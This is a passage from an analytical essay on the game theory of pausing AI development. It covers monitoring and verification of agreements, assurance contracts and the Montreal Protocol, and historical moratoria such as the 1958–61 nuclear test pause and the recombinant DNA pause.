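Without an agreement, each country gets 1.0. The agreement is worth its cost only until month 18.9. In month 24, the monitors could still deter a breach, but neither country would be willing to pay them. A fixed deadline for detection also stops working. Requiring monitors to find any breach within a year is just adequate at the beginning, but if a breach began in month 12 and they found it ten months later, the country that was behind would already have caught up.

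Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, with these results.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
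| The country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader | never |
| The countries are equal in all respects, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal in all respects, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

If the cost is halved, cooperation can hold until too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a breach to succeed. If the cost is doubled, cooperation would require a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than the window is even on the first day.

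When rivals are more evenly matched, there is less time to detect a breach and answer it. In the main scenario, the country that is behind makes 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries, and this source runs out as the country catches up with a leader that has stopped. A country that has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research doesn't slow down in the same way. It would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between these two countries could at least begin.

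These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values that the countries place on survival and control. In the model, overtaking a paused leader is decisive, although in Gan's scenario a follower that did so would still finish second, because the leader would resume at the end of the pause and reach the final milestone first. The model's monitors also never raise a false alarm. The shrinking of the window is more robust than the dates, since it occurs in every variation that starts with a window. But it depends on computing power growing, so in this model an agreement that also froze computing power would keep the window from shrinking.

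Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. With the least monitoring that deters a breach, a country does as well by breaching as by complying if the other complies, so any doubt that the other will comply is a reason to race. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both would pay for gives a 49% chance of a timely report, and a country then needs to be only about 36% confident that the other will comply. But paying for that much monitoring uses up everything the countries gain from the agreement. So there is a case for paying for more monitoring than deterrence requires, but less than the maximum.

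### Whether the victim would really race

Monitoring deters a breach only if the country that discovers it is willing to restart. In Gan's example, that country gets R = 1.0 by restarting and S = 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. If S were higher than R, it would put up with the breach. Its rival could work this out in advance, so even perfect monitoring would not deter the rival.

Restarting recovers a share of control over the technology, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threat to restart stops being credible if the probability of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%. The game is then Chicken, as in McAdams and Nadler's experiment.

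This limits how far danger can help a restriction. Gan also runs the game with the technical scenario's own risks, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause about 2%. At first, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to respond to be credible, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is then worth too little to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

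Governments may also hesitate for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to act on its opponents' violations, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. This is a sceptic's generalisation that needs testing against the record of past restrictions, but the mechanism is plausible. A government that has staked its reputation on an agreement loses something by admitting that the agreement has failed, which lowers R relative to S. Even if the government eventually acts, the time it spends arguing about the evidence uses up part of the response window. In Gan's example, a two-month delay brings the end of cooperation forward by eight months.

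Parties can make the threat more believable by preparing a response that would do them less harm to carry out. A country could limit its restart to recovering the lead it had before the breach, or agree on sanctions in advance. A smaller penalty deters less, so detection has to be more likely.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the more serious problem is what inspectors learn. An arms agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating is likely to be detected. It also has to be secure, meaning that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to abandon the agreement and use what it has learned to attack or to build weapons that exploit the other side's weaknesses.

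A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose that inspections with a chance q of catching a breach in time also reveal secrets, and that a party that openly abandoned the restriction to exploit those secrets would get 2 + 4q instead of 2. Deterring a secret breach requires q to be at least 1/3, but if q is above 1/2, exploiting the secrets is worth more than the 4 points from joint compliance. Both requirements are met when q is between 1/3 and 1/2. If the inspections are twice as revealing, so that the payoff is 2 + 8q, exploiting the secrets is worth more than joint compliance once q is above 1/4, so no level of inspection meets both requirements.

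In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming. However strong the temptation to cheat, they could increase inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Distrust therefore prevents an agreement in this model only when the inspections needed to overcome it are too dangerous to accept.

In one of their cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but inspectors could not be sure of this without access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these places most of all, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons. A party that has complied may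 therefore still refuse an inspection, which makes refusal ambiguous evidence of a breach.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how poorly supplied it was. The great powers did limit large warships, which could be counted without inspectors because they took years to build in open shipyards. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that cover different periods and weapons, and they support their account with the governments' own records. The cases are good evidence that fear of disclosure can block an agreement, but they don't establish how often it is the main obstacle.

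AI resembles the warships in that large data centres are visible from space, but it also has features of the harder cases. The same chips serve customers and train new models, and the people and code that an inspector would want to examine also hold a company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic faced a commercial version of this conflict between inspection and secrecy when it decided to remove evidence from METR's published report. If concerns about secrecy doubled the effective cost of monitoring, they would rule out Gan's agreement from the start.

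The usual reply is to design inspections that reveal less. In the 1980s negotiations over the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either. The final treaty gave inspectors more limited access. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. People also disagreed about how dangerous inspections were. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

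Coe and Vaynman suggest two other ways to ease the conflict. Better remote sensing reduces the need for inspectors, as satellites did for the first agreement to limit long-range missiles. A third party could inspect each side and report only whether it had complied, although both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that political upheaval inside a country can make an agreement possible. Rivals that had relied on an informal understanding then tend to accept light monitoring, while those that had expected deception tend to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

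*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes the closest AI equivalent to the missile sensor. Each AI chip would include a second processor that could produce verifiable reports of how the chip had been used. In principle, a country could then prove that it had kept within a limit without showing anyone its models or code.

This means countries would have to trust the hardware instead of the inspectors, even though a rival might have designed the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the system together and explain every choice, or that each could supply its own version of the critical parts, with the system working only when both versions agreed. An international body would also have to oversee production and keep a register of powerful chips that lack the second processor. Aarne and Petrie think a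 basic version could expand fairly quickly, but that the very high assurance wary governments might demand would take longer.

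## Conditional promises and minimum participation

A party can avoid stopping alone by making its promise to stop conditional on the promises of others. Suppose two developers with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 can each sign a promise to stop that takes effect only if the other signs too. If both sign, both stop and get 4. If only one signs, its promise lapses, and both race and get 2. A developer that signs gets 4 or 2, and one that refuses gets 2 whatever the other does. Because neither can end up stopping alone and getting 0, the confidence a developer needs that the other will stop falls from 67% to zero.

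The same promise would work in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer can't get T by refusing to sign, because its refusal leaves the other free to race. But both cases assume that signatories keep their word. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, which models countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts, finds that the countries are back in the original game if they are free to break these promises.

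### The assurance contract

An assurance contract applies the same idea to a group. Each signatory promises to act only if enough others sign. In many crowdfunding campaigns, for example, donors pay only if pledges reach a target.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A resident may refuse to help because he expects the others to build it without him, which is called free riding. He may also refuse because he expects too few people to help and doesn't want to waste his effort. Even people who would never free ride might refuse for this second reason if they didn't know their neighbours felt the same way. The mayor can remove this worry about wasted effort by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up.

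Suppose five developers are considering a pause, which works if at least four of them stop. If it works, those that stop get 4 each, and a developer that keeps going gets 5. If fewer than four stop, those that stop get 0 and the others get 2. Under an assurance contract with a threshold of four, nobody has to stop until four have signed. Each developer's payoff then depends on how many of the others sign.

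| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

A signatory risks nothing before the threshold is met, because it goes on racing like everyone else. Once four developers have signed, each of them has to stop and faces two risks. The fifth developer may stay out and gain ground, and one of the four may secretly breach, which would leave only three actually stopped and reduce their payoff to 0. A fifth signature would protect them against a single breach.

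The contract can still fail for lack of signatures. A developer that expects nobody else to sign has no reason to sign, because its own signature would change nothing. Everyone refusing is therefore an equilibrium, and it is harder to escape if signing has any drawback, which in Tabarrok's town might be the walk to the town hall. If signing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1, through legal fees or worried investors, the developer gets 1.9 by signing a contract that fails and 2 by not signing.

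*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* is a 2026 proposal for an assurance contract among individual researchers. Each would promise to leave work on AI capabilities for some months if a minimum number of employees at every leading laboratory promised the same. A website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies. According to the proposal, researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and some would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. If an employer found out who had signed, signing could hurt those researchers even if the walkout never happened, which could be a serious problem for the proposal. A single laboratory with too few willing employees could also block the pledge, because the minimum must be met at every laboratory.

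### Paying signatories if the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which a sponsor promises each signatory a bonus if the threshold is missed. Suppose a foundation offers the five developers 0.5 each on these terms. A developer that expects the contract to fail now gets 2.5 by signing and 2 by refusing, so everyone refusing is no longer an equilibrium. Three signatures aren't an equilibrium either, because a fourth developer would raise its own payoff from 2 to 4 by signing. In every equilibrium without randomised choices, exactly four developers sign, the pause goes ahead and the foundation pays nothing.

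If the threshold is five, signing is a developer's best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, which gives the contract its name. With a threshold of four, signing isn't dominant, because a developer that is sure the other four will sign prefers to stay out.

The bonus can also attract developers that don't want a pause. Suppose all five would rather race, because a pause is worth only 1 to each of them. Three can then sign, confident that no fourth developer will, and collect 0.5 each. The foundation has spent 1.5 and there is no pause. To avoid this, it needs a fair idea of what a pause is worth to the developers, who may not reveal it. Tabarrok also considers a large group in which each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. A sponsor who charges for success and sets the terms to maximise profit then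 succeeds only about half the time.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which bonuses limited to early contributors were very effective at raising the success rate. A commenter in the online discussion *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* relays Tabarrok's corrected figures: 44% of projects succeeded without bonuses, and 61% and 67% with two versions of them. These experiments were about raising money, so they don't show whether a bonus could persuade a company to give up a lead over its rivals. A bonus large enough to matter to a leading AI company would also need a very rich sponsor.

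### Why outsiders gain

In the example with five developers, the one that stays out gets 5 while the signatories get 4, so each would rather stay out while the other four sign. The contract can still succeed, because a developer that stays out risks making it fail: its signature might be the one missing. If each developer signs with a probability of 8/9, none of them can gain by changing its plan, and the contract succeeds 90% of the time.

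If the threshold were raised to five, no developer could stay out while the others paused, but a single developer committed to racing could prevent the pause. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of being willing to sign, the chance of reaching a threshold of four is 92%, compared with 59% for five. The higher threshold also may not be credible. If four have signed and the fifth refuses, the four still do better by pausing without it, since they get 4 instead of 2. The fifth developer can expect them to rewrite the contract, so it has little reason to sign.

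Treaties have the same weakness, since no court can force a country to join or stay in one. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) defines a treaty as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. It concludes that when many countries share a resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has published a version of the model with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that anyone cuts is worth 10 to every country, and a country's costs rise with the square of its own cuts. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members cut more because they take account of the benefit to each other. Each member cuts 120 units in a treaty of three and 160 in a treaty of four. If a fourth country joined a treaty of three, total cuts would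 rise by 240 units, which would be worth 2,400 to it, but its own costs would rise by 3,000, so it stays out. With three members, the ten countries together gain 57,200, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation.

A simpler example shows when a larger treaty can be stable. Suppose ten countries can each stop some dangerous activity. A country that stops takes a loss and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Treaty members stop only if there are enough of them that each gains more than it loses.

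| Cost of stopping | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When the cost is 2.5, each of three members gains 0.5. If one left, the other two would lose by complying and would abandon the treaty, so all three stay. A fourth country gets 3 outside the treaty and would get only 1.5 inside it. When the cost is 9.5, even nine members would lose by complying, so all ten must join and nobody can free ride, but each gains only 0.5. A large treaty is stable here only when there is little to gain from it, because members will abandon it over one departure only if they were barely gaining from it.

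Threats of future retaliation, like those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, could in theory keep countries in a treaty with more members. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that governments can renegotiate. If one country leaves, the others may do better by keeping the agreement than by abandoning it to punish the country that left. With three or more countries, renegotiation can make full cooperation impossible to sustain.

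Barrett's argument applies to problems that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has a reason to free ride in an assurance game, so one way to sustain a large treaty is to change the payoffs until the decision to join becomes an assurance game.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Its first version required members to freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Every country would benefit from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it made these cuts, so countries were tempted to stay out.

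The treaty began as a conditional promise. Under the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), it would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The second condition was more important, because without it the treaty could have bound eleven small countries while the main users remained unrestricted. Both conditions were met on time, and 29 countries had ratified by the end of 1988. European Community members could also meet their consumption limits jointly, but only if all of them joined the treaty. Seven of them and the Community itself deposited their ratifications on the same day.

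Once the treaty was in force, members had a year to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside it. From 1993, a member's exports to those countries would count toward its own consumption limit. The treaty also provided for a later ban on imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Because a country outside the treaty could be exempted if it showed that it was meeting the limits, the restrictions were aimed at free riders and not simply at countries that hadn't signed.

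To see how these rules could work together, suppose that giving up the chemicals costs a country 3, and that a country outside the treaty loses 10 multiplied by the members' share of world trade. If members account for 20% of trade, staying out costs only 2, so the country stays out. Once they account for more than 30%, staying out costs more than giving up the chemicals, so it joins. If the treaty takes effect only when its members account for two-thirds of trade, staying out costs at least 6.7 from the first day, and no country has to give up the chemicals while the group is too small for its sanctions to attract others.

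A poor country for which giving up the chemicals costs 8 would still stay out, but it would join if paid 2. The Protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years and promised help with the costs. A 1990 amendment, which entered into force in August 1992 according to the UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*, backed this help with a dedicated fund. Barrett argues that payments alone would have achieved little, because rich countries would have been tempted to free ride on each other's contributions. But payments made joining attractive to poorer countries and made it fairer to threaten them with sanctions.

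The threat also had to be credible, since a trade ban hurts the countries that impose it. According to Barrett, members had a selfish reason to carry it out because they worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, and a ban protected their industries from this. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other members indicated that they would restrict its trade, and this worked. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Protocol, and *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* dates the complete global phase-out of CFCs to 2010.

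It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the treaty's design. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, scientists largely agreed about the danger, and most countries expected the benefits of acting to exceed the costs. For some influential countries, cutting CFCs made sense even if no other country did so. The largest users may therefore never have faced a prisoner's dilemma. If so, the case is good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can bring in the remaining countries once the main ones have agreed, but weaker evidence that they can get the main ones to agree.

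Negotiators later reused this design in the Kigali Amendment to the Protocol, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment's trade measure depends on a minimum level of participation, according to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*. Applying such a measure to all greenhouse gases would be much harder, since making almost anything releases some of them. Barrett warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy in that case. Members of an agreement restricting AI could refuse to sell chips or computing services to outsiders, but this would work only if the outsiders couldn't get them elsewhere.

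### Penalties only for those who promise

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced the threat of penalties. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied a different design, in which a developer faces a penalty only if it makes a promise and breaks it.

Their starting point was a model in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Two developers race for a large prize. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but it has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If the race is short, the prize matters far more than any earnings along the way. As a share of the prize, and adjusted for how soon the prize arrives, the payoffs are then roughly

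C = 1/2, T = s(1 − r), R = s(1 − r)/2 and S = 0,

where complying means being careful. Both developers prefer joint care to a careless race if r is above 1 − 1/s. But the model is evolutionary, which means that developers in a large population tend to copy whichever behaviour has been more successful. Care is favoured in this process only if it is risk-dominant (C + S > T + R), which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

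If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these two values are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers become careless although they would all be better off careful. The race is a prisoner's dilemma from 33% to 67%, and from 67% to 78% it is an assurance game in which carelessness is the risk-dominant choice. In a longer race, earnings during the race matter more, and careful developers can do well at lower levels of risk.

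*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can promise to be careful before they start. A promise takes effect only if both developers make it. If one then breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows the offender down. In much of the range between 33% and 78%, the most successful developers are those that make the promise, keep it if their rival makes it too, race if the rival refuses and punish a rival that cheats. When only the developers themselves can punish, this works best if punishment slows the offender much more than the punisher, for example by a full unit of speed against 0.3. If both lose a full unit, some developers that promise and cheat survive. When an institution punishes, halving the penalty weakens the results.

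Below 33%, most developers refuse to promise and race openly. Han and colleagues consider this desirable, because carelessness then gives developers a higher average payoff. A penalty for all careless work would suppress carelessness even here, so one advantage of voluntary promises is that a regulator doesn't need to know r. But the payoffs don't include harm to the public. If a disaster would hurt many people who have no stake in the race, society might want developers to be careful at levels of risk where they would refuse to promise care. The model also assumes that cheating is discovered after each round.

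Because this model pairs developers, each can race when its rival refuses to promise. Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, extended the idea to groups of five in which a commitment forms only if enough members make it. Without penalties or rewards, commitments improved cooperation only at a threshold of three. With penalties for breaking a commitment, cooperation was most common when the threshold was four or five and the penalties were strong. At low thresholds, players who refused to commit took over the population, so there was hardly anyone to punish. With weaker penalties, thresholds of three or four could sustain some cooperation. When an institution instead rewarded members who kept their commitments, cooperation was common at every threshold.

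*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) adds payments between the parties. Two firms can pay a fee to join an arrangement in which they adopt different technologies and the firm with the more profitable one compensates the other. A third party can reward firms that comply and penalise those that don't.

All of these results come from simulated populations. In the race experiment with human players, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to people's choices and found that it matched them best when it assumed that players copied success only weakly and often tried strategies at random. Players couldn't make commitments in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether people would use them as the models predict.

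## Why past moratoria held or failed

Four past restrictions offer a rough check on these models outside the laboratory: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the pause in recombinant DNA research of 1974 to 1975, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and the understanding among scientists since 2015 that nobody should yet create children with edited genes.

| | Nuclear tests | Recombinant DNA | Biological weapons | Heritable editing |
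|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did complying pay if others complied? | Yes at first, but less for the side that was behind | Yes, for a few months | For the United States, but perhaps not for the Soviet Union | For nearly everyone |
| Was the line clear? | Yes | Mostly | For weapons, but not for research | No |
| Could others see a breach? | In the air, but not always underground | Probably | Rarely | Only if the scientist told them |
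| Could they answer it? | Partly within two weeks, fully within eight months | Yes, by cutting off funds | Not in kind | Only afterwards |
| What did the parties believe? | Each suspected the other of preparing to test | Others would go ahead unless asked not to | Many Soviet scientists thought the Americans were cheating | Most expected compliance |
| Did it hold? | For almost three years | Yes | The Soviet Union broke it from the start | One scientist broke it |

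### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout had made the tests unpopular around the world. At the end of March 1958, just after an unusually intense series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the United States carried out its scheduled tests. President Eisenhower complained in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the promise came in bold headlines and the exception in small type.

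That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a system to detect tests was feasible. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower then made his own promise that the United States would suspend tests for one year from the start of negotiations unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. His advisers had also discussed a nine-month pause, but Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that the United States would then seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready.

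The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through more nuclear tests in September and October 1958, and the moratorium almost failed in its first week. The Soviet Union was still testing after the talks opened on 31 October. On 7 November, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this relieved the United States of any obligation to suspend its tests, but that it would continue to do so for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. If the United States had followed a grim trigger strategy, in which one violation ends cooperation permanently, the moratorium would have ended that week.

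The promises became weaker over the following year. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported that in August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to test unless the Western powers did. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) announced on 29 December that the American commitment would lapse in two days. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but promised to give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The other three powers refrained for another 20 months, though little held them back except their expectations of one another and the consequences of resuming first.

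Each side could be confident of detecting some kinds of breach but not others. The Geneva scientists estimated that a network of 170 control posts would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Nobody built the network, and the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that later American tests suggested it would work less well than the scientists had thought. Eisenhower's science adviser warned him that a 100-kiloton bomb exploded in a large enough cavern might look like a half-kiloton one. That scenario was far-fetched, since even a ten-kiloton test would have needed a hole of about a million cubic metres. American analysts had also greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

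By 1961, these doubts had become an argument for testing. The director of the CIA told President Kennedy in April that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck. In May, American defence officials and scientists argued that the United States had to move forward because it didn't know what others would do. The same reasoning leads two parties in an assurance game to race. A scientific panel that summer couldn't say whether the Soviet Union was testing secretly, but saw no urgent need to resume testing. In early August, Kennedy told his advisers that the United States should resume fairly soon, although he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

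On 10 July, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that he had decided to resume tests in the autumn, according to Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). When the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that further tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev angrily told him to leave politics to politicians. The Soviet announcement, which Wellerstein dates to 30 August and Burr and Montford to the 31st, accused the Americans of being about to test underground. There was some truth in this, but the Soviet decision came first. The Soviets set off their first explosion 49 hours after the announcement, according to Time's *Russia*.

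American sensors detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately but had not detected the preparations for it. The United States answered on 15 September with an underground test of 2.6 kilotons, far smaller than the Soviet one. It was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. By then the Soviets had carried out a series of more than 40 tests.

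Kennedy explained the delay in a broadcast address, published by the White House as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He argued that a free country cannot keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never take place, or keep its laboratories on standby in case another country breaks an agreement. He therefore ruled out another moratorium without inspections. Kennedy was defending his decision to test, so he had reason to stress the danger, but he identified a problem that the models of detection leave out. A party that complies in good faith may lose its ability to answer a breach quickly, so the response window can close even if the rival's capabilities stay the same.

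In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the developers could tolerate a delay of 21 months, so an eight-month delay would not by itself have made the breach worthwhile. But if joint compliance is worth 3 instead of 4, the response has to come within seven months, and eight is too long. The moratorium probably did become less valuable to Khrushchev, who was in a crisis with the West over Berlin and wanted to look strong. He was also behind in testing, since the United States had tested nearly 200 weapons and a Soviet diplomat put the Soviet total at 70. American scientists had recommended a ban to Eisenhower in 1958 partly because it would preserve the American lead. As in Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that was behind had less reason to accept a freeze.

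The moratorium may have postponed more tests than it prevented. At the average rate of the previous six years, the three countries would have carried out about 110 tests in the 34 months it lasted. The United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than 200 in 1961 and 1962.

In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections, partly because the Americans wanted eight to ten a year and the Soviet Union would allow only two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered his country's relative weakness, an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. So the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without inspectors. It allowed underground tests, which kept the weapons laboratories working and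 so made complying less risky if the other side cheated. The treaty restrained the parties less than the 1958–61 moratorium had, but all three stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed and carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests between them.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg was planning an experiment at Stanford with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to warn him against putting such genes into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work aside.

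Berg had given up his experiment, but by 1974 other scientists were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them planned the same kind of experiment. Berg was shocked, and that April he and several colleagues decided to appeal to the whole field.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. For a third type, which used DNA from animals, they asked only for careful thought. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The letter also proposed an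 international meeting early the next year.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, despite protests from many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories, but there are good reasons to believe it. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the first cloning experiment, so some of the people best able to continue the work had promised not to. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to publish the experiment to get credit for it, which would have exposed the breach. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also paid for most of the research and could withdraw its funding.

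Scientists also lost little by waiting seven months, as long as their competitors waited too. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. This situation is close to an assurance game, and a public letter from the leaders of a small field was well suited to it. Berg had already tried stopping alone, so the case also offers an unusual comparison between private restraint and a public appeal.

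The meeting took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. An overwhelming majority voted to let most of the research proceed under suitable containment. In July 1976, the NIH issued rules that assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The four physical levels ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. At the middle of the three biological levels, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

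Graded rules are harder to agree on than a complete stop, but this field had a conference to debate them and one main funder to settle disputes. The rules also gave scientists less reason to cheat, since most experiments were allowed in some form. But they came as the research was becoming commercially valuable. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin using a plasmid that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for an American bioethics commission, describes the breach as inadvertent. The group learned of its mistake on 1 March, destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a plasmid certified in April, which Cook-Deegan considers less safe than the first.

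The laboratory's directors announced their success in May without mentioning the breach. By October the breach was public, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had worked so fast when a team at Harvard was taking much longer. Rivals who know how long an experiment should take can sometimes spot a breach that inspectors have not seen.

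The announcement also provoked a backlash that the scientists had not intended. By asking for a pause, they had told the public that their work might be dangerous. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the research, and members of Congress introduced at least 16 bills to regulate it, none of which became law. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Scientists who remember that reaction may be slower to sign the next appeal.

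### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also permits work with germs and toxins for peaceful or protective purposes, so a laboratory that studies anthrax might be making a vaccine or a weapon.

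The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme as it was joining the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) traces the expansion to the early 1970s, when the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

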